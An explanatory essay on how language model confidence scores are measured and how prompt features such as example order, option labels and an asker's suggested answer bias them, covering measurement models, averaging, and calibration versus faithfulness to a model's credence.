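# Systematic prompt biases and random noise in language model confidence

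## What a confidence score is and how prompts change it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write replies by drawing one word or fragment at a time according to these probabilities. Researchers also use the probabilities and the replies to estimate how confident a model is that a claim is true. They want these estimates to help users judge how far to rely on an answer, to distinguish between models with equal test scores and, more ambitiously, to train models to report their uncertainty honestly.

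A model's confidence in the same claim changes with features of the prompt (the text that comes before the answer) that are irrelevant to the claim, such as the order of worked examples, the letter beside an option or the answer the asker favours. Many of these changes go in a predictable direction, unlike ordinary measurement noise. Anyone using confidence scores has to judge whether the model has a single underlying degree of belief that the scores measure imperfectly.

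A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. A *confidence score* is the number a researcher gets from a model under one prompt. It is disputed whether confidence scores measure a credence.

### From logits to log-odds

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, refines these lists in a long series of layers, and at the end computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit. It can be negative, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function then converts the logits x into probabilities p:

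p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

The exponential makes every term positive while preserving the order of the logits, and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1. T is the temperature, which the user sets. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely tokens.

Probabilities are an awkward scale for studying bias, so much of the analysis uses log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.2 has −1.39. One advantage of log-odds is their simple relation to the logits. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the softmax formula implies that the log-odds of "Yes" equal the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature, T. A logit difference of 1.39 therefore gives a probability of 0.80 at a temperature of 1, 0.67 at 2, and 0.94 at 0.5,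 with no change in the network itself.

Log-odds also make shifts easier to compare. Under Bayes's rule, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a hypothesis, and many prompt biases do roughly the same. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. Someone who looks at raw probabilities might conclude that a prompt feature affects doubtful claims but not near-certain ones, even though it shifted the log-odds of both equally.

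### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the common techniques for assigning confidence scores into three groups. In the first, a researcher reads token probabilities directly. If the model gives the token "True" a probability of 75% after the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", the confidence score is 0.75. In the second, the researcher asks the model many times who directed the film and counts the answers. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, the score is about 0.95; if it gives that answer in 40, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, the score for Fincher is about 0.40. In the third, the researcher asks for a percentage ("How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?") and uses the model's reply as the score without adjustment.

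For one-token answers drawn at random, the frequencies over many trials converge on the token probabilities, so counting answers estimates the same number more slowly. A stated percentage is also made of sampled tokens, so a model that replies "75%" could have replied "70%" or "80%" on another draw. Keeling and Street set aside another, exploratory technique, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activations whether a statement is true.

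### Do the scores track a credence?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write that a model is 75% confident mean it literally. Such sentences look like descriptions, and researchers support them with measurements, which would be odd if there were nothing to measure. The sentences cannot be shorthand for predictions about the next token, because they concern propositions about films, medicine and much else. They also cannot merely report a calibrated number, one for which 80% of the claims scored at 80% turn out true. Several of the researchers who build these measures want honest models, and they warn that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person. In giving this warning, they assume that the model has its own confidence, which the imitation would fail to report.

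Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. By credences they mean psychological states that help cause behaviour, rather than a formal summary of consistent choices. A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence for such states, because training on human text would produce those reports whether or not the states existed. Capabilities are better evidence. GPT-4 could navigate a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout. Graded internal estimates of the layout would explain this, but so might learned statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict the truth of statements better than chance, which shows that the network carries information about truth, but that information may not take the form of a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees.

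Finally, Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, the measuring techniques may fail to track them. A single stated percentage depends on which tokens happen to be sampled. Frequencies over repeated trials depend on the temperature and on sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens, both of which the user controls. Keeling and Street accept that sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 would remove these distortions, but they find no explanation of why the frequencies should then reflect a credence. Token probabilities apply to tokens rather than to the propositions that credences are about, so a researcher needs a bridge principle to infer credences from them.

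To compare the candidates, suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 in total to equivalents such as "sure" and "absolutely", 0.15 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably", and the remaining 0.13 to words that don't answer the question, such as "triangle".

The simple bridge principle takes the credence to be the probability of "Yes", here 0.50. It fails because "sure" also affirms the proposition, and there is no reason to leave it out. The additive principle sums the probabilities of all affirmative tokens, which gives 0.60. But the denials sum to 0.15, so the credences in the claim and its negation add up to 0.75 instead of 1. The normalised principle fixes this by dividing the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, which gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. It ignores "triangle" on the grounds that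 the word expresses no attitude to the claim, but it also ignores "probably", which does express one. Counting "probably" would mean combining two scales, the word's probability of 0.12 and the moderate confidence it denotes, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do so. The three principles give log-odds of 0, 0.41 and 1.39 for the same output.

Improving the formula would not resolve a further objection, which is that models sometimes give different output probabilities to questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ..." If a principle ties the credence to one wording, the choice of wording is arbitrary.

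This objection is the most serious one for studying prompt effects. Researchers can run more trials to reduce random variation, fix the temperature, and compare prompts under a single bridge principle even if the absolute level of confidence is open to dispute. But repeating one wording doesn't show what another wording would have produced. The natural remedy is to pool answers across many wordings. Keeling and Street consider this in a footnote and reply that it would need its own theoretical reason for expecting the credence to show up in the pooled result.

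### Which features of the prompt matter

The effects of rewording a prompt tend to look like noise because nobody can predict which phrasing will produce the higher score. Deviations that average to zero over the conditions sampled are *random error*. A *systematic bias* is a deviation whose direction researchers can predict from the prompt condition, and they distinguish several kinds.

Some biases arise from demonstrations, the labelled examples that often precede a question. If three of four sample film reviews are labelled "positive", majority-label bias pulls the model's prediction for the next review towards "positive". Recency bias pulls the prediction towards "negative" if the last two samples have that label. Common-token bias favours answer words that are common in training texts. In a question about where an author was born, it favours "America" over a country that those texts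 rarely mention.

Multiple-choice questions add two biases that are easy to confuse. A model with option-identifier bias favours the option labelled A, even when that label is moved to the bottom of the list. Position bias is a tendency to favour options near the top of the list, whatever their labels.

In the last prompt change, the asker suggests a different answer. Adding "I think it was Tarantino, but I'm not sure" lowers the model's confidence in Fincher, and the suggested-answer shift is the size of that drop.

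### Three readings of prompt variation

A model might score the Fincher claim at 0.80 under the plain question and 0.60 after the asker has mentioned Tarantino. Three readings fit these scores equally well. In the first, *one credence plus error*, the model has a single credence in the claim, and each prompt yields an imperfect measurement of it. Psychologists make the same assumption when they posit a true score behind a person's varying test results. In the second, *a credence that the prompt changes*, both scores may be accurate, because the asker's opinion is part of the model's evidence and reading it really does lower the model's credence. In the third, *no credence*, the scores describe how text continues after two different openings, and neither they nor their average measures a degree of belief.

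Part of the case for *no credence* depends on what a belief is. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that beliefs are held to a standard of truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, rewards a model only for matching the statistics of its texts, so by pretraining's standard even an accurate internal picture of the world is correct only insofar as it helps prediction. Later training on human ratings can reward truthfulness, and the internal states it selects can become beliefs. For models trained this way, the paper proposes a credence built from next-token probabilities. If this is right, *no credence* may be correct for a purely pretrained model but wrong for the chatbot a company makes from it, and a bias in the pretrained model would be little evidence about the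 chatbot.

The credences that models state also violate basic axioms of probability, a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) counts an internal state as a belief only if it tracks the truth, coheres with other such states, can be decoded by the same method across topics, and guides the output. A good verbal report is not enough. Millière and Buckner's survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), concludes that current methods do not meet that standard and adds that probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Measuring a model's internal states is therefore not guaranteed to avoid the problems with prompts.

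*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) drops the assumption that a language model has a single view and treats it as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. It deliberately varies the prompt and measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. The result is again a number between 0 and 1, but it depends on which variations the researcher chose. *Martingale Score* (2025) takes the more cautious position that confidence scores do not reliably reflect a model's true degree of belief, a wording that assumes the model has one. It treats internal belief as an open research problem. In its experiments, a separate model judges the written reasoning and scores the belief expressed there.

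Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend the attribution of beliefs to language models, offer some support for *a credence that the prompt changes*. They suggest that some failures of consistency involve internal representations that exist but are extremely complex and sensitive to context. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) provide further support by separating how strongly a model supports a claim from how stable that support is. They used probes on 12 models to estimate the stability of each believed claim, defined as the share of other propositions the model does not reject under which support for the claim stays above a threshold. The strength of a belief accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, taking the median model in each of three subject areas. Among beliefs of matched strength, the less stable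 ones moved further on average when a user repeatedly challenged them, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Two claims with the same score under a neutral prompt can therefore have quite different scores when a user pushes back.

The best evidence so far for *one credence plus error* is an experiment by Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They presented nine models with 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. One requested a probability, two a rating or a range, and thirteen a yes-or-no decision, most of them with stated thresholds, costs or betting odds. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z per case, the supposed belief,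 drives all 16 responses. For a decision under prompt j,

log-odds of "yes" = a_j + b_j × (log-odds of z), with b_j above zero.

For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well. The predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance, which partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint about stated percentages. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions changed with framing. For instance, many required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

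Under this formula, a model can hold a single belief and still show a framing effect. Each prompt has its own constant a_j, so a prompt that raises the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount in every case does not count against the model or change the ranking of cases. Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test, which used the same constants for all framings and made predictions for a framing absent from the fitting data. For the strongest models, these predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance.

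In the same experiments, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason in writing about a case several times, and sampled several probability reports after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reports for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The prompt had not changed, so some of what looks like error around a fixed credence may be change in the credence itself. The 16 prompts differ in the kind of answer they request and in how they present the stakes, but they do not systematically vary the order of demonstrations, the letters beside options or the asker's opinion. The experiments therefore do not yet show whether a single hidden number also explains reports affected by those biases.

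## Stating what "one credence plus noise" claims

The reading *one credence plus error* becomes testable only when someone writes it as an equation and says how the error may behave. Call each claim whose confidence a researcher measures an *item*, numbered i, and call each setting of the prompt features that an experiment varies a *prompt condition*, c. Let s be the log-odds of a confidence score and θ (theta) the log-odds of the credence. Then

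s_ic = θ_i + e_ic

where e is the error. If a model's credence in the Fincher claim is 0.88, θ is 2. Scores of 0.92 and 0.84 have log-odds of 2.44 and 1.66, so their errors are +0.44 and −0.34. As it stands, the equation excludes nothing, because some set of errors will reconcile any credence with any scores.

### True scores and real states

Psychologists use the same equation for test results. In the standard version, classical test theory, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick (1968) defined a person's *true score* as the expected value of the observed score, which is the average over endless imagined repetitions of the test. The error is the observed score minus that average, so its mean is E[s] − E[s] = 0. No experiment can refute this because it follows from the definition.

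Even a model with no opinion about a claim has a true score. For example, a model might give 0.90 to every question beginning "Is it true that" and 0.30 to every question beginning "Would you agree that", regardless of the claim that follows. A researcher who uses the two openings equally often gets a mean log-odds of 0.67 for every claim, equivalent to a probability of 0.66, and errors that average zero. A researcher who uses "Is it true that" three times out of four gets a probability of 0.81. The true score depends on the researcher's mix of prompts and carries no information about the subject of the claim, whether films or medicine.

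The equation becomes a substantive claim about the model if the true score stands for a state that exists apart from the measurements. Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended this view of psychological measurement in 2004, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies it to language models. On this view, a test measures an attribute only if the system has that attribute and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Favourable statistics do not establish either condition. For example, a model may agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and an experience of time, and Lin notes that nobody has shown that current language models have either.

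For confidence scores, the causal requirement means that a single internal state must influence the answers to prompts that look quite different. Smolin and Wilder's experiments are relevant to this requirement because a hidden number inferred from some responses predicted the others. Averaging over prompts doesn't help establish a shared cause, because an average can be calculated whether or not the responses have anything in common.

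### Four rival models

Suppose a researcher repeatedly measures a language model's confidence in three claims under a neutral prompt and gets average log-odds of 2, 0 and −1. The researcher then repeats the measurements after telling the language model that the asker doubts each claim. The table gives four models of the second prompt's effect, with invented scores for each. The scores are averages over enough repetitions to make e negligible.

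| Model | Equation | Scores under the second prompt | Result that would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | s = θ_i + e | 2.0, 0.0, −1.0 | The average score differs between prompts |
| Constant offset | s = θ_i + d_c + e | 1.2, −0.8, −1.8 | The shift differs between items by more than noise allows |
| Item-varying offsets | s = θ_i + d_c + g_ic + e | 1.9, −1.6, −1.7 | Scores under one prompt fail to predict scores under another |
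| No stable item component | s = d_c + g_ic + e | −0.4, 1.2, −0.8 | Scores under one prompt predict scores under another |

*Noise only* makes a stronger assumption than classical test theory because it requires errors to average zero within each prompt condition, not just across the whole mix of conditions. If the asker's doubt lowers the average log-odds by 0.8 and the gap does not shrink with more repetitions, *Noise only* is wrong.

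In the *constant offset* model, the prompt adds the same amount d to the log-odds of every item. To reject this model, a researcher needs to know how much the measured shifts would vary across items by chance. Suppose repeated scores for an item under one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the researcher takes 25 scores per item under each prompt. Noise alone would then give the measured shifts a standard deviation of 0.14 across items. If their observed standard deviation is 0.6, the offset is not constant.

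The *item-varying* model allows a separate deviation g for every combination of item and prompt, so it can fit any table of average scores exactly. It becomes informative only when someone restricts g, for instance by predicting that a suggested answer shifts the language model's confidence most on obscure claims. Smolin and Wilder's formula restricts g by multiplying the log-odds of the hidden belief by a slope b_j that belongs to the prompt. A slope of 0.5 changes log-odds from 2 to 1 and from −1 to −0.5, so the shift varies between items but depends only on the belief, and the ranking of the items stays the same.

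Researchers can reject the hypothesis of *no stable item component* by showing that items with high scores under one prompt tend to have high scores under another. If θ has a variance of 4 across items, and g varies independently in each condition with a variance of 1, the average scores under two prompts correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. Such a correlation supports a stable component, but that component need not be a credence. For example, familiar names might raise the probability of "Yes" under every prompt, regardless of the model's credence in the claim.

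Under all of the models, the data cannot determine the absolute level of the credence, because adding 0.4 to every θ and subtracting 0.4 from the offset in every condition leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. An experiment can therefore show that the asker's doubt lowers scores by 0.8 relative to the neutral prompt, but it cannot show that the neutral prompt has no bias without an outside standard or a further assumption.

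### Random error that looks like bias

Average probabilities are a poor basis for rejecting *noise only*, because errors that cancel in log-odds do not cancel in probabilities. For example, if a credence has log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and the error is equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5, the scores are 0.97 and 0.62, which average 0.80. The average is below 0.88 because a probability that close to 1 can rise only slightly but can fall much further. If the error instead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the average is about 0.81. By symmetry, a credence of 0.12 then averages about 0.19, and only a credence of 0.5 has an average equal to itself.

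Two prompts that differ only in noise can thus appear to differ in bias. For example, a credence of 0.88 gives an average probability of 0.87 if the error in log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.81 if the standard deviation is 1.5. Averaging the log-odds before converting to a probability gives 0.88 for both prompts. Taking the median also works, since half the errors fall on each side. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are still a problem because their log-odds are infinite, and replacing them with values such as 0.01 and 0.99 brings back some of the distortion.

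Psychologists met this problem when some studies of human judgement found underconfidence and others found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error around perfectly calibrated judgements can produce both, depending on how the data are sorted. Suppose the log-odds of the credences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across items, and the errors have the same standard deviation. Items with a credence of 0.88 receive an average score of 0.84, which looks like underconfidence. Items with a score of 0.88 have an average credence of only 0.71, because scores that high usually include an upward error. If the credences are calibrated, 71% of those claims are true, and the model looks overconfident.

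Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence this way seem to use the word to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Whichever meaning is used, the arithmetic applies to any noisy score, so a calibration curve alone cannot show that a model's credences are too extreme.

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) extended the idea to apparent violations of probability theory. In its account, people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory, and they misread each case with a small probability d. A proportion p then produces an average estimate of (1 − d)p + d(1 − p), which equals d + (1 − 2d)p, so random misreadings shift the average predictably toward 0.5. With d at 0.1, a probability of 0.9 produces an average estimate of 0.82, and one of 0.05 produces 0.14.

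Some combinations of estimates cancel the distortion. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Every estimate contains an extra d, and the extras cancel because two terms are added and two are subtracted. P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should also equal zero, but two terms are added and only one is subtracted, so the result exceeds zero by d on average. People's estimates agree closely with the first equation, and Costello and Watts took this as their main evidence that people reason by the rules of probability. Crupi and Tentori (2016) criticized the further claim that the same noise explains well-known biases in human reasoning.

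The Bayesian sampler, a rival account of human judgement, reaches the same average by another route. A person draws N mental samples of an event whose underlying probability is θ (here a plain probability, without the log-odds) and combines them with a prior that favours the middle of the scale, as if β extra samples had come out each way. The average judgement is

θ × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

With eight samples and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, the same result that misreading gives with d = 0.1. Both accounts assume that the incoherent answers come from a coherent set of probabilities.

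Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied these accounts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They took 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B". The judgements deviated from probability theory in the same pattern as people's. The deviations grew with the excess of positive over negative terms and were smaller in larger models. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question five times, the answers varied most for events judged near 0.5 and least for those near 0 and 1.

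The Bayesian sampler also predicts that variation. With the values above, the standard deviation of the judgements is 0.14 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and 0.06 for one at 0.95. But normally distributed error with a constant standard deviation in log-odds has a similar effect, because a given step in log-odds changes probabilities near 0.5 more than those near 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not distinguish between the two accounts of human judgement. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because next-word prediction can, under certain assumptions, be equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity.

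Their results show that an incoherent set of answers can come from coherent credences, but they are weaker evidence that such credences exist. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern of deviations, and such a person would have no stable item component. Answers do vary between events, so this extreme case is false, but the pattern of deviations doesn't rule out something close to it.

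### Noise, lean and spread in current models

A newer experiment, reported in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), separately measures the quantities that distinguish the rival models. It tested seven current language models on the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z)P(X|z). In one type of item, the language model reads reports on a claim together with the track records of the sources. Potash then asks, in separate calls, for the probability that the claim is true, the probability that a source is careful, the probability of the claim if the source is careful, and its probability if the source is careless. The last three kinds of answer imply a second probability for the claim. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of this implied probability.

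Under *noise only*, the residuals should scatter around zero. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", and used the variation between wordings to estimate the noise. The part of the residuals that persists across wordings has two components. Its average over all items is a shared lean, which corresponds to a constant offset between the direct and indirect routes. Its variation around that average is the spread, which corresponds to offsets that vary by item.

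Rewording noise ranged from 0.16 log-odds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.64 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Four of the seven models also had a persistent residual whose 95% interval excluded zero. These residuals ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.35 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and nearly all of their size came from spread rather than lean. The lean never exceeded 0.14 in size, and its sign differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 had an estimated persistent residual of zero, but the interval reached 0.14.

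GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, and almost the same noise. But GLM's persistent part was 0.11, with an interval that included zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. Asking each model repeatedly and averaging its answers would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's.

The Bayesian sampler can produce a persistent, item-specific residual even from a single set of coherent credences. For example, credences of 0.9 that the source is careful, 0.8 in the claim if it is careful and 0.2 if it is careless imply a credence of 0.74 in the claim. If every answer shrinks towards the middle by the rule 0.8θ + 0.1, the direct answer is 0.69 and the indirect one is 0.65. The residual is 0.17 log-odds, and it would be zero if the source were equally likely to be careful or careless. Potash's data are therefore inconsistent with noise that averages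 to zero in log-odds for several models, but they don't show that the underlying credences conflict. They also don't show how large the noise is under bigger changes of prompt, since the three wordings differ only in a few opening words.

### A measurement model for panels of judges

The constant offset model already has a practical use in evaluation. Companies and researchers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better, and they pool several such judges to reduce error. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, model the probability p that judge j prefers answer A of item i under prompt condition c:

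log-odds(p_ijc) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε_ijc

Here q is the strength of the judges' shared preference for answer A, and a is how strongly a particular judge responds to it. The judge's tendency to favour whichever answer the dataset lists as A is b. Changing the prompt, for example by reversing the order of the answers, shifts the log-odds by δ for the whole panel and by a further κ for the individual judge. Random error is ε. If q is 1.5, a is 1.2 and b is 0.3, the judge has log-odds of 2.1 under the original prompt, or a probability of 0.89. If δ is −0.4 and κ is −0.3, reversing the order lowers the log-odds to 1.4 and the probability to 0.80.

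Neither δ nor κ has an item index, so both are constant offsets across items. If reversing the answers matters more for close contests than for clear ones, the equation can only include that difference in ε, which treats it as noise. Ba and colleagues set δ and κ to zero for the original prompt. This convention is necessary because the data determine only differences between offsets, but it doesn't make the original prompt neutral. For example, a constant preference for the answer shown first would be partly included in b.

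In this equation, q is a consensus inferred from all the judges, not the credence of any one model. Ba and colleagues do not treat it as proof of which answer is correct. A judge with a stable opinion that differs from the panel's would be modeled as having large errors. To study a single model, a researcher would have to drop the panel, estimate q from that model's responses alone, and collect enough prompt conditions and repetitions to separate q from the offsets.

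Ba and colleagues use the fitted equation to flag verdicts that may be wrong. Across five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong for 19% to 37% of items. Their risk score combines the panel's uncertainty, the mismatch between each judge and the others and, where available, the sensitivity to changed prompts. In the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong on average, compared with 17.4% when the best simpler measure was used to select the half. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the judges were unanimous but wrong, and their preference was among the most sensitive to answer order. These tests show that the equation helps find errors, but not whether the offsets are the same for every item.

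Evaluators also borrow a statistic from classical test theory called *reliability*, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If credences have a variance of 4 across items and errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. On a more uniform set of items, where credences have a variance of 0.25, reliability drops to 0.2, even though the model and its errors are the same.

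*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Louis Zhu, 2026) shows this problem in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model checked short science answers against ten-point checklists and returned usable verdicts on 180 answers. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the answer key, which contains no errors. In simulations that kept the model's error rate at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Consistent mistakes can even raise the coefficient. Random errors at the same rates would have given about 0.47, but the model's errors clustered within answers and questions, and KR-20 includes such clusters as if they were real differences between answers.

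Repeating the measurement under one prompt captures only the randomness of drawing tokens. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge returned identical scores on two runs, which gives a perfect reliability coefficient however bad the judgements are. Louis Zhu recommends varying the wording of the instruction and estimating how much variance the wording contributes. This approach comes from generalizability theory, which divides measurement error among its sources. In his simulations it detected the effect of wording even in a judge with no randomness, although estimates from only three wordings varied widely.

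### What averaging removes

The average of n scores under a single prompt condition is θ + d plus the average of n errors. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√n. For σ = 1.5 and n = 100, that is 0.15. The offset d is the same in every score, so averaging does not reduce it. If d is 0.8, the average of 100 scores is a precise estimate of a number 0.8 above the credence.

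Averaging over prompt conditions removes offsets only if they cancel across the sampled conditions. Showing two answers in both orders cancels a position bias that is equally strong in each direction, but rewording the question fifty times with the same answer always first leaves that bias in the average.

Pooling different models has a related limit. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, the average over n judges has an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With ρ at 0.3, averaging seventeen judges reduces error variance about as much as averaging three independent ones, and no number of judges could match four independent ones. Ba and colleagues give reasons to expect such correlations, including overlapping training texts and similar training on human preferences. Judges may then agree because they share a bias, so unanimous agreement is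 weaker evidence than it appears.

An approach that takes less compute is to request several estimates in one reply and average them. Averaging repeated estimates from the same person can improve accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single estimates with weighted averages of five estimates across six model configurations. In one task, the prompt mentioned a number from an unrelated random generator and then asked for a factual quantity. The number was 1.5 times the true answer in half of these prompts and the true answer divided by 1.5 in the rest. The anchoring index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimates move in full proportion to it.

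For Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, the index fell from 0.946 with single estimates to 0.338 with five. The high number produced estimates about 2.15 times those produced by the low one in the single-estimate format, and 1.32 times in the five-estimate format. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. These figures are descriptive and were not among the preregistered tests that Jhang retained as confirmed. Of the 45 preregistered tests, which covered both the biases and the effect of the format, 11 confirmed an effect. Only one effect, a harmful one, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important. When a prompt stated that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, the five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points. The same format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

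The five estimates are not independent, because the model writes them one after another in a single reply. Each can depend on the numbers before it, and an anchor that affects the first may carry over to the rest. The request can also change the answers. In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights alongside the estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that call for Bayes's rule. When Jhang averaged the same five numbers with and without the weights, the errors differed by only 0.05 points.

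## Choosing the standard: the correct answer or the model's own credence

A confidence score can be biased relative to the correct answer or relative to the model's own credence. Someone deciding how far to rely on a model's diagnosis needs the scores to be *calibrated*, so that 80% of the diagnoses scored at 0.8 are right. The bias relative to the model's credence is the offset d in the equation s = θ + d + e, and it matters to someone asking whether the model has a single credence. The two biases can differ in size and direction, and a correction that removes one can create the other.

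### One score, two standards

The standard measure of how far scores fall short of calibration is the expected calibration error, which *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) defines as

ECE = E[ |E[Y | p] − p| ]

Here p is the score, and Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The inner expectation is the share of claims with score p that are true, and the formula averages the distance between that share and p.

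Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of 1,000 claims, and 800 of them are true. If it reports 0.6 every time, it is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.2. But its reports are *faithful*, meaning that they match its credence. Adding 0.98 to the log-odds of every score raises them from 0.41 to 1.39, which changes the score from 0.6 to 0.8. This reduces the calibration error to zero, but the scores now overstate the model's credence by 0.2.

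| Credence | Score | Claims that are true | Calibrated | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 80% | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 80% | No | No |

A researcher can observe the score and the share of true claims, but not the model's credence. The two calibrated rows have the same score and the same share of true claims, so no calibration test can distinguish them.

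The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* also has a measure called faithfulness, but it compares the stated confidence with the truth, based on how surprising the correct answer is given that confidence.

### What a gain in accuracy shows

Statisticians routinely correct predictions by adding a constant to the log-odds. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes doing this to formulas that predict which children will die in hospital. The method leaves the weight of each symptom unchanged and adds one correction factor, estimated from observed deaths. A fuller version, which *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses to check predictions, also estimates a slope:

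log-odds of the outcome = α + β × (log-odds of the prediction)

Ideal predictions have α = 0 and β = 1. With the slope β fixed at 1, the 1,000 claims above give α = 0.98. The same correction can improve the predictions of a mortality formula, which has no credence, so better predictions are not a sign that the correction has revealed a credence.

The same point holds for a language model that does have credences. The Brier score, the average squared distance between a prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), falls from 0.20 to 0.16 when the reports of 0.6 become 0.8. It would fall by the same amount if the model's credence had been 0.8 and the prompt had pushed the report down to 0.6. The correction would then recover the model's credence, whereas in the original case it moves the report away from the credence.

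Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, is no better a guide to the model's credence. Adding 0.98 to the log-odds changes "no" to "yes" wherever the score was between 0.27 and 0.5. If most of those claims are true, accuracy rises, whatever the model's credence in them. Methods such as contextual calibration, which estimates a prompt's offset from an input with no content, can also improve accuracy. Those gains are evidence that the methods are useful, but not that they recover the model's credence.

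*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) concludes that a probe trained to predict whether a model's forecast is correct recovers a confidence that the model's words distort. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. But it was almost exactly as good as the stated confidence at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones. Its advantage was in calibration, which a probe can learn from the correct answers used to train it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, so a simple curve that maps 0.93 to 0.70 would close much of the same gap without any information from inside the network.

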